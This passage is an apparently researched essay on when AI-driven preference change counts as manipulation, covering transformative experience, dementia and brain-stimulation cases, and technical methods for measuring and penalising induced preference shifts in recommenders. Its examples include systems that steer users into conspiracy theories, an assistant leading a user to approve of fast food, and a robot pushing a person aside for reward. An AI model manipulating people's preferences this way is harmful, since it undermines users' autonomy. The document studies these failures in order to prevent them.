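The Russian knew what he was afraid of becoming, but some changes can't be understood in advance. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they say you can't understand its value until you are a vampire too. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes your core preferences. Her main real example is having a first child. Prospective parents can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and what they care about may change once the child arrives. We might distrust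 the vampires because Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires, and asking existing parents helps less than it seems to for the same reason.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Paul proposes that we can choose authentically by asking whether we want to discover who we would become. But that doesn't help someone who has to choose between two transformative experiences.

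Agnes Callard argues that people often start to care about something before they understand it. She calls this aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine may not yet know what to taste for, but she can still have what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something's value. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of a music appreciation class. You must already care a little about classical music to sign up, and you take the class because you don't yet see what is so good about it.

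An aspirant's current preferences are therefore a poor baseline by her own standards. If a streaming service played the music student only what she enjoyed on the first day of the class, it would respect her tastes but frustrate her plan. If Ana had messaged her sister before installing the app, "I ought to pay more attention to politics," that would suggest her interest had already begun, but it would be little evidence that her taste for quarrels had.

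Ana's year contained no single transformative experience, but people can also be transformed gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. A first coffee or a first dinner doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together people may find that they care about things they could never have imagined. A feed could also change someone gradually, through many articles.

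### Two patients

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defended neutrality about people's values) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. She painted, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagines that, while she was well, she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. If she now gets pneumonia, should her doctors treat it?

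Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. He argues that we respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives by their own convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so her earlier decision keeps its authority. He accepts that there might be other reasons to treat her, but thinks treatment would violate her autonomy.

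Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that healthy people know little about what life with dementia would be like for them, and that once they have it, they can't revise their instructions to reflect what they learn. She also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. Dresser would give priority to the current interests of the woman with dementia, who enjoys her days.

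Dworkin's view resembles a baseline fixed in the past, while Dresser's is closer to one that changes with the person's present preferences. The choice between them depends on whether Margo's contentment needs her reflective approval to count. She can no longer give that approval, so her contentment can't count if approval is required. If it isn't required, her earlier self seems to be making decisions about someone else's pleasures.

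The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described a different conflict in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a current to the brain. Three years later, the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but he became bedridden. They found no setting in between, so he could either live in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors considered him competent to decide only without the stimulation, and in that condition he chose the stimulation and the ward.

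A device can also change what someone chooses without making them incompetent. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator that helps her movement but lowers her mood. She understands her options equally well whether the device is on or off. With it on, she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place, but with it off, she is more willing to face a harder operation that might remove it.

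Meier and D'Sa recommend asking such patients twice, once with the device on and once with it off. If Ruth's answers differ, her doctor could follow the one from her usual state, the latest one or the earliest. The doctor could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one both times. Showing her the reasons would probably be the most informative option, but she would always have to judge them with the device either on or off. Meier and D'Sa conclude that she has no neutral point of view from which to decide. They also don't assume that the answer given with the device off is the authentic one, since a device someone has lived with for years can become part of who they are.

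### Four tests

A change of preference might be legitimate if the person consented to it beforehand, endorses it afterwards, directed an open process that led to it, or can reverse it.

| Change | Consent beforehand | Endorsement afterwards | Open and self-directed | Can go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian loses his ideals | No, he tried to guard against it | Presumably | Unclear | Nothing prevents it |
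| Someone becomes a parent | Often, without knowing what it will be like | Often | Partly | No |
| A student learns to love classical music | Yes | Yes, if the class works | Yes | She can leave the class |
| Margo develops dementia | No | She is content, but can't assess the change | No | No |
| The patient returns to stimulation | Yes | His mania impairs his judgement | He chose it, but the current does the rest | Largely, but he would be bedridden |

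The patient with the stimulator gave unusually well-informed consent. He had already lived through the mania, so he knew more about what he was choosing than a first-time parent does. But he accepted the mania because he wanted to be able to move. If, while manic, he wanted to buy three cars, his earlier consent wouldn't make that wish a good guide to what he really wanted.

Requiring consent for every change would also be too strict. Few people agree in advance to become more patient or to lose interest in a band. Consent also means little if people don't know what they are consenting to. Meier and D'Sa think that doctors should tell patients before surgery that a stimulator may influence their later decisions. Similarly, Ana's consent would cover her app's effects on her interests only if the app had told her that it might have such effects.

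### When the influence produces the approval

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed endorsement afterwards as the test for nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. For example, employers nudge staff by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. On this test, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

The test works well if people have a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them act on it. But *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) acknowledges that people might be content with the results of several different nudges, or that the nudge might produce the preferences by which they later judge it. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. *Nudging for changing selves*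 (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses cases in which people approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

Suppose Ana's app had come in two versions. One steers her towards politics, and after a year she is glad to have become an informed citizen. The other steers her towards cycling, and after a year she is glad that she didn't waste her time on politics. Both versions pass the test. An app that only taught its users to be pleased with whatever they were reading would pass too. Alice's AI assistant got her to approve of fast food in much the same way.

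Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that almost everyone has to revise their understanding of themselves at some point, for instance after a divorce. For patients with brain stimulation, they think the question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. This question is sensible when treatment frees someone from an obsessive disorder that had distorted her life. It is less helpful for mania, because a manic person may well feel liberated.

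Pettigrew instead proposes weighing a person's past, present and future values together, so that the values a nudge creates aren't the only ones that count, but someone has to choose the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the approach treats our future selves like other people.

A person's later endorsement of a change is still some evidence that it was legitimate. If Ana came to regret her interest in politics even though the feed had every opportunity to make her like it, her regret would count heavily against the change. Her approval counts for less, because we would expect it whether or not the change was legitimate.

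### Jazz, a cult and a video feed

Since a person's new values can lead them to approve of the change that produced those values, Nora Ammann judges a change by how it came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She reasons that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

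Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and gradually learns to appreciate the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- Finley had no particular view of jazz until a recommender system showed them video after video about its joys. A few weeks later, they are obsessed.

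Loving jazz is equally harmless in all three cases, so the difference must lie in how each person came to love it. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time. Elsa may have joined the cult freely, but it deliberately undermined her ability to leave. Finley's case is in between. Nobody drugged Finley, but they had no earlier inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, the platform served its owner's commercial interests, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use. Ana's case is most like Finley's.

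AI systems might also stop people from changing in ways they would direct themselves. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that stating values as explicit measures narrows what people notice. Students who pursue high grades may stop noticing whether they are curious, because grades don't measure curiosity. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant looks only for hobbies that fit the values George already has, he may never come across one that would have changed them. The mechanism is plausible, but these examples don't show how often it happens.

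This makes it risky to protect Ana by enforcing a baseline. If the app held her to one political article in ten because that was what she read in her first weeks, it could stop her from developing an interest of her own. It is much safer to use the baseline to detect influence than to have the feed restore it.

One reader of Ammann's work questioned whether self-determination is enough. He imagined a pill that pays you $1 million but makes you 1% more like a mass murderer and more willing to take the next pill. You take each one freely, yet you end up as a person you would have been horrified to become. Ana's clicks follow a milder version of this pattern. She chose each article, and each one made her a little more likely to choose the next. To avoid counting the pill's changes as a person's own, we would have to look at the whole sequence and ask whether the person could foresee where it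 was going.

The criterion can also be too strict. Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway is dangerous. A person couldn't turn back in the middle, but she might be glad to have crossed, and a better-informed version of her might agree. Ammann accepts that requiring a legitimate process means missing some good changes. For instance, her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She thinks dropping the requirement risks much worse outcomes, and offers self-determination as a starting point that needs further testing.

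### The way back

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested making life-changing decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, as when a couple live together before marrying. This lets people learn something before they commit. But a person who reverses a decision may still be changed by having made it.

Switching off a brain stimulator does not undo all of its effects. Meier and D'Sa report that most of the psychological effects depend on the current, although they can take up to a few hours to wear off. But the electrodes permanently scar the brain tissue, and effects that are reversible at first may become permanent after long enough stimulation. Ruth would also remember what she thought while the device was on. A feed's effects can last without any current to sustain them. In the experiment on X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, even after the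 researchers switched it off.

Being able to reverse a change is also little use to someone who doesn't want to. The Russian could have become a socialist again at any time in middle age, but he no longer wanted to. Ana can delete the app, but she won't if it has made her fond of it. Reversibility does protect people who have begun to doubt a change, so it matters whether the app makes leaving easy and shows her other things to read.

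### Asking people how they want to change

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that we can't tell whether a change was welcome from knowing what caused it. Even if we knew exactly how much the feed had increased Ana's interest in politics, we wouldn't know whether she was grateful for it. They think the only way to find out is to learn her meta-preferences.

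People can have wishes about their future preferences as well as about their present desires, which Frankfurt described. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to come to like them because he feels he is missing out. People also have views about how their preferences should change. Ana might be happy for good reporting to draw her into politics but object to an app that does it by making her angry.

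If a recommender could predict its effects on users, it could ask their permission first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about how it will affect them. They also suggest that the system tell users what preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, he can explain that he only watched them with his mother, and the system can treat those viewings as an exception.

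This handles aspiration well. The music student wants to want something new, so a service that helps her do that isn't working against her. But wishes about change can't be all that separates welcome influence from manipulation, because we could object to the false report about Ana's rent even if she had never formed a view about how apps should influence her.

Meta-preferences can also change. Ashton and Franklin hold that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But they accept that a serious illness can change such wishes, and that a recommender could aim to change them too, though they don't know how easy this would be. Ana's feed might show her essays arguing that anger is the mark of a good citizen. If the essays convinced her, she would stop minding the quarrels.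 Her clicks might look the same as before, but they would now pass a test based on her current meta-preferences.

Using a person's meta-preferences from a year ago as the baseline raises the original dilemma again, because people can have good reasons to revise those too. For example, someone who stops feeling ashamed of a harmless pleasure hasn't necessarily been manipulated.

A more modest use of her earlier meta-preferences is to judge how her preferences changed without judging what they became. We could ask whether the Ana of a year ago would have accepted this way of changing her mind. She might have said that she was willing to learn from evidence, arguments and experience, but not to let an app wear her down. This test allows her to reach preferences she didn't expect, and it doesn't rely on approval that the feed may have produced. But someone needs to have asked her before the feed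 had much effect, or to make a good guess at what she would have answered.

It also works only for people who accept some ways of changing their minds. The young Russian told his wife to refuse any change of mind, whatever its cause. If he had later spent ten years among the peasants and learned that they wanted a school and lower rents more than they wanted the land, following his instructions would still have meant ignoring him.

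## How can an uninfluenced baseline be defined and computed?

We need to measure a change in someone's preferences before we can judge whether it was acceptable. Suppose instead that politics makes up 30% of Ana's reading when she installs the app and 60% a year later. If the app had shown her articles at random, the figure would now be 45%. If she had never had a feed, it would be 20%, because her interest would have faded after the election.

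The feed has shifted her reading by 30 points if the baseline is where she started, 15 points if it is where a random feed would have taken her, and 40 points if it is where she would be with no feed. An auditor who allowed shifts of up to 20 points would pass the app under the random-feed baseline and fail it under the other two.

The app's logs contain her starting figure. A platform could estimate the random-feed figure by giving some users a random feed for a year, if enough of them put up with it. The no-feed figure is the hardest to get because she didn't spend the year without a feed. All of these figures describe what she reads, and how well that reveals what she prefers is a separate question.

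### Learning how preferences move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to compute uninfluenced baselines before a platform releases a new recommender.

The method starts with a choice model, a formula that links preferences to choices. The model describes each article and each user's preferences as lists of numbers, and combines the two lists to calculate the article's value to that user. A user's chance of choosing a type of article is proportional to how common it is among the articles she sees, multiplied by e^(β × value). The number β measures how consistently she picks what she values. Suppose Ana sees equal numbers of political and cycling articles, and values them at 0.6 and 0.4. She picks politics 55% of the time if β is 1, and 69% of the time if β is 4.

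The next step is to learn how preferences change. A neural network takes a user's past lists and choices and estimates her next preferences. Her real preferences are hidden, so training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through the choice model, predict her next choice well.

The network can then simulate a feed that nobody has tried. It estimates the user's preferences, the new feed offers her a list, and the choice model picks an article. The network adds that pick to her history and repeats the process. Simulating a random feed gives an estimate of natural preference change, which is how her preferences would have developed without the influence under study. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would study how preferences develop in someone who could take in all the available content and fully control how her own preferences changed. No such person exists, so they use the random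 feed as an approximation.

One way to measure how far a feed has moved someone is to compare the value of the articles they chose under their actual preferences with the value of the same articles under their baseline preferences. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ana reads only about politics and cycling, and that an article's value is its topic's share of her reading. She now reads six political articles and four on cycling, which are worth 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.2 under her current preferences. If the baseline is the preferences she would have had with a random feed (45% politics, 55% cycling), the same articles are worth 6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.55 = 4.9, so the distance is 0.3. If the baseline is her preferences when she first installed the app (30% politics, 70% cycling), they are worth 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.6, so the distance is 0.6.

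Finally, the method trains a recommender whose reward is the sum of its articles' values under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and her random-feed preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally. A feed that makes Ana love something she would otherwise have disliked gains on the first value but loses on the other two.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check its estimates against users' true preferences only in simulation. They compared recommenders trained for long-run engagement, with and without the penalty, and one that considered only the next choice.

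| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

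With the penalty, long-run engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, while the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Without the penalty, the long-run recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and into one region, where users chose more predictably and were easier to please. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

The penalised recommender was trained to raise the combined score, so the rise in that score shows that the penalty can work as a training signal, but it doesn't show that users were better off. Because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, the results also don't indicate how often real feeds shift them.

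A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates, which were good enough to rank the recommenders correctly. They overestimated the score of the long-run recommender without the penalty (8.91, against a true score of 6.33) and underestimated that of the penalised one (14.87, against 16.05). Real users would probably be harder to predict, because their preferences also depend on what they believe about the world.

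### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The later paper by Carroll and colleagues (2024) uses doing nothing as its baseline. Standard models of AI decision-making have one fixed reward function, but this paper's model has one for each state of mind a person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A policy influences the person if the likely course of their reward functions over time differs from what it would be if the system did nothing. This definition covers any difference, including accidental side effects and improvements.

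The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at +100.

Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, with each score reflecting his preferences at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and conspiracies earn 100. Over ten steps, they earn 100 and 800. So a system that looks at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he originally wanted it never to do so. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-run clicks implicitly have this objective, since each click reflects the user's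 preferences when she clicks.

Adding the two Bobs' scores together assumes that both use the same scale, and nothing in the model guarantees that. If the earlier Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist and the system will run for ten steps, −100 may seem too small a score for the first step, and he could make it −1,000 instead. The later Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each could keep raising his scores to outweigh the other's.

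### Whose scores should count?

The paper compares eight objectives that a system could have when people's preferences change. Besides Bob, it considers Derek, an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Here is what the system would do under five of the objectives if Bob starts in his natural state.

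| Objective | How it scores what the system does | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | By the person's preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Keep pushing him to write |
| Final | By the preferences the person ends up with | Show him conspiracies | Push him until the last step |
| Natural-shift | By the preferences the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Keep pushing him to write |
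| Constrained | By current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Unanimous improvement | By every preference the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The initial objective gives the right answer for Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracies. If he recovered, it would steer him back towards them. It also fails Derek, since his original ambition counts in favour of a life he now hates.

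The final objective excludes everything the person wanted before the system changed their preferences. Even over a single step, maximizing it means showing Bob conspiracy theories, because he will be pleased with them afterwards.

The natural-shift objective avoids holding people to their original preferences, because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't help Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, and that ambitious self approves of every push. The objective also doesn't reward a system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

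The constrained objective forbids influence, but it is very restrictive. A tutoring system could not lead a pupil to like mathematics unless the pupil would have come to like it anyway. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfied the constraint was to do nothing.

Unanimous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence if none of the person's possible selves would prefer that the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. This protects both the natural Bob and the converted one. But doing nothing always passes, and when the selves disagree strongly, it may be the only policy that does. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, and suggest that when no action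 is clearly good, people might reconsider whether to build the system.

### When corruption and education have the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores further nudges at +100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

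Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on this structure must treat the two alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it leaves Diana on the couch. If it gets Diana to exercise, it converts Bob. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and no objective of this kind does both. (Some would say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish not to be bothered, in which case the conflict disappears.)

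The same is true of education. A pupil who finds algebra tedious and later loves it could have the same scores as someone recruited by a cult. The scores show that the later self approves and the earlier one did not, but not whether the person could have left or whether anyone lied to her.

One could object that the model leaves out whether the content is true, how it influences the person, and how the person wants to be changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that reward functions could usefully score changes from one state of mind to another, which would let people express meta-preferences. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. If these facts were added, the baseline would measure only how much the system had changed Diana, and the added facts would determine whether the change was objectionable.

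### A budget for influence

Instead of choosing between no influence and unlimited influence, Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. Their constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy with those under a reference policy. At step t, the gap is

Δ(t) = d(expected preferences under the system, expected preferences under the reference policy)

where d is some measure of distance. The constraint has two parts:

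- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, where B is the total budget.
- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, where δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

The reference policy doesn't have to be inaction. For educational software, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor. A program would then use up little of its budget if its pupils came to like algebra about as much as they would with a good tutor.

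Suppose that the gap between Ana's reading and the random-feed baseline grows evenly over twelve months, from 1.25 points in the first month to 15 in the last. The monthly gaps add up to 97.5. If the gap from the no-feed baseline grows evenly to 40 points over the same period, the total is 260. A budget of 100 would therefore allow the feed under the random-feed baseline but forbid it under the no-feed baseline.

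Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. If Ana's reading matched the random-feed baseline for eleven months and then jumped 15 points above it, the gaps would total only 15. With B at 100 and δ at 15, that jump would stay within both limits and use much less of the budget than the gradual change. To limit speed, the constraint would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

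Comparing expected preferences can also hide a change. Suppose the reference policy would leave Ana at 45%, while the feed has an equal chance of leaving her at 20% or 70%. Her expected share is 45% either way, so the gap is zero, even though the feed is certain to move her 25 points. The 2024 paper's definition of influence would detect this because it compares the whole range of likely outcomes instead of the average.

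Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the reference policy for others to choose. They warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. In such cases, a strict budget could prevent a system from helping a gambler quit.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

An influence budget limits how much a system may influence someone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the system's incentive to do so. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards the system for the effects of its actions, except those that result from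 changing the delicate part.

In their simplest example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 point. The short path would earn it 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short path. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world, but has no reason to bring them about. (It also has no reason to help the person out.)

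Suppose Ana's feed can show her either local stories or a series on a scandal for two days. She would click on three local stories each day. She would click on two scandal stories the first day and, having become interested, six the second. An ordinary feed picks the scandal, which gets eight clicks to the local stories' six. A feed with a path-specific objective must estimate the second day's clicks as if her interest hadn't grown. The scandal then counts for only four clicks, so the feed picks the local stories.

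This calculation also needs a baseline for what Ana's interests would otherwise have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. The most principled is to simulate her interests under some trusted default policy, such as a random feed. If that isn't possible, designers can use a rule of thumb for how interests usually develop, or hold Ana's interests fixed at their starting point.

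They tested all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people always became more interested in whatever the feed showed them. Each version reduced preference drift without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, and the one based on a default policy did slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the feed was completely random.

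A feed with no incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people hear arguments from many sides. But if the articles that most interest someone also tend to radicalise them, a feed designed only to interest them could do harm even with no incentive to radicalise them.

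These effects are also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment can't isolate them without further assumptions. An experimenter can choose whether to show Ana the scandal, but can't show it to her and then observe what she does on the second day with the interests she would have had without seeing it. A simulation can do this, but its accuracy depends on how well it models Ana.

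### Experiments with real users

Platforms have begun to provide some of the evidence these methods need. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses KuaiRand, a dataset that includes 893,793 cases in which a video platform inserted a randomly chosen video into someone's feed. These cases show how people respond to videos the recommender didn't pick for them. But the rest of each person's feed was still personalised, so the data can't show how tastes would develop under an entirely random feed. The dataset also doesn't record which video each random one replaced.

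*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a larger intervention at Netflix. The company randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each, and for five weeks recommended one category, such as series or unscripted shows, more often to each group. This gives good estimates of how recommendations affect what people watch. However, someone may watch more unscripted shows because the home page displays them more often, without coming to like them any better.

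A later Netflix experiment, in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), compared newer versions of the recommender with the one they replaced. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to upgrade, but both groups had a personalised recommender. If the old and new versions both made people fonder of crime dramas by the same amount, the experiment would not detect this change.

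The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer to measuring a change in the users themselves, because it included questions about their political attitudes. Before it began, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on therefore comes from the other 24%, who may differ from the rest. For the 76%, the experiment could only switch the algorithm off, and it still influenced their chronological feed because people kept following accounts it had led them to.

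An experiment can also change the system that researchers are studying. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed how users behaved, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the effects on engagement outlasted the campaign. Similarly, if Ana took a month off from political articles, her feed might be different afterwards, so any lasting change could come from the break, the altered feed or both.

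None of these experiments gave one group of people a fully random feed or no feed for a year and then compared their preferences with everyone else's.

### Random articles and talkative colleagues

Even that experiment would not measure what people want when nothing influences them. A random feed draws on whatever publishers produce. If they doubled their political coverage before an election, the feed would show Ana more politics, and her baseline might rise from 45% to 55%. The personalised feed would then seem to have moved her by only 5 points, even if it had shown her the same articles. A random feed would also include articles that hardly anyone chooses to read, so it may bore people in a way that life without a feed would not.

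Having no feed could also mean several things, since Ana might have bought a newspaper or used another app instead. Even in simple examples, someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. In one example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. They count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

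The baseline also depends on whether other people have personalised feeds. Suppose that politics makes up 60% of what Ana reads with her feed, and would make up 20% if nobody had one. If only she went without, the figure might be 35%, because her colleagues would still discuss at lunch what their feeds had shown them. Her own feed's effect is then 25 percentage points, while the effect of everyone's feeds together is 40. An experiment that switches off the feed for a few randomly chosen people measures something closer to the 25-point effect. If nearly everyone has a feed, there may be no group from which to estimate the 40-point effect.

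### Two feeds pushing the same way

Now suppose Ana uses two apps that both push her towards politics, and either one alone would have raised the share of her reading that is about politics from 20% to 60%. If we remove either app, her share stays at 60%, but if we remove both, it falls to 20%. Each app therefore has no influence on her when compared with its own absence. Each company could truthfully report that Ana would read just as much politics without its app, and each app would satisfy an influence budget of zero.

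The obvious remedy is to remove both apps at once, which requires knowing about both and having data from each. We also have to decide what else to remove. Ana's colleagues got her interested in the election, and a friend may have given her good reasons to follow it. If we remove everything that might have changed her mind, we can no longer use the baseline to tell manipulation from good advice. But removing only the apps means deciding which influences are suspect before doing any calculation.

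Removing both apps shows that together they moved Ana by 40 points, but not how much of that to attribute to each. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect by removing the apps one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results. Removing the first app changes nothing, and removing the second accounts for all 40 points, so each app gets an average of 20. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between the companies, but it doesn't predict the effect of banning one app. Ana would still read 60% politics because of the other.

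## How well can a model predict what a particular person would prefer?

Even an experiment that removed both of Ana's apps would show only what she reads. Inferring what she wants from that would still require assumptions about how her wants lead to clicks.

### The same clicks, opposite wants

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. The usual methods assume that people do what is best by their own standards, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be inferred without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes, and it turns the reward function's scores into actions, which are all we observe.

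Suppose we knew what Ana would do in every possible situation. At least three explanations would still fit:

- **She is rational.** Her reward function gives 1 point to whatever she does and 0 to the alternatives, and her planner picks the highest score.
- **She is perfectly perverse.** Her reward function is the exact opposite, and her planner picks the lowest score.
- **She wants nothing.** Everything scores zero, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway, like a reflex.

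For any reward function, some planner would turn it into Ana's behaviour. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because this holds even if we know everything she would do.

The choice model that Carroll and colleagues used for recommender systems shows how this happens. With β at 4 and values of 0.6 for politics and 0.4 for cycling, Ana picked politics 69% of the time. If we change β to −4 and the values to −0.6 and −0.4, β times each value stays the same, so she still picks politics 69% of the time. But now she prefers cycling and tends to pick what she likes less. Only the model's assumption that β is positive rules out this second interpretation.

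Ana and her friend disagree in a similar way, although nobody thinks she is perfectly perverse. Ana says she now likes politics and her clicks show what she wants. Her friend says she still mostly wants to read about cycling and food, but the feed exploits her and she acts against those preferences when it is in front of her. Both explanations predict that six in ten of the articles she opens will be political.

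Seeing the year without the feed wouldn't settle this either. If two in ten of the articles Ana read that year had been political, she could say that she would have wanted different things. Her friend could say that Ana wants the same things either way but manages to act on them only without the feed. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this kind of case in an appendix on manipulative adverts. They say that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. To apply this to Ana, we first have to decide which reward function is hers. They also note that the definition has no natural zero, so a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her preferences.

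### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for Ana's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations in the list. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite.

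They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant social security number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect differs for wine.

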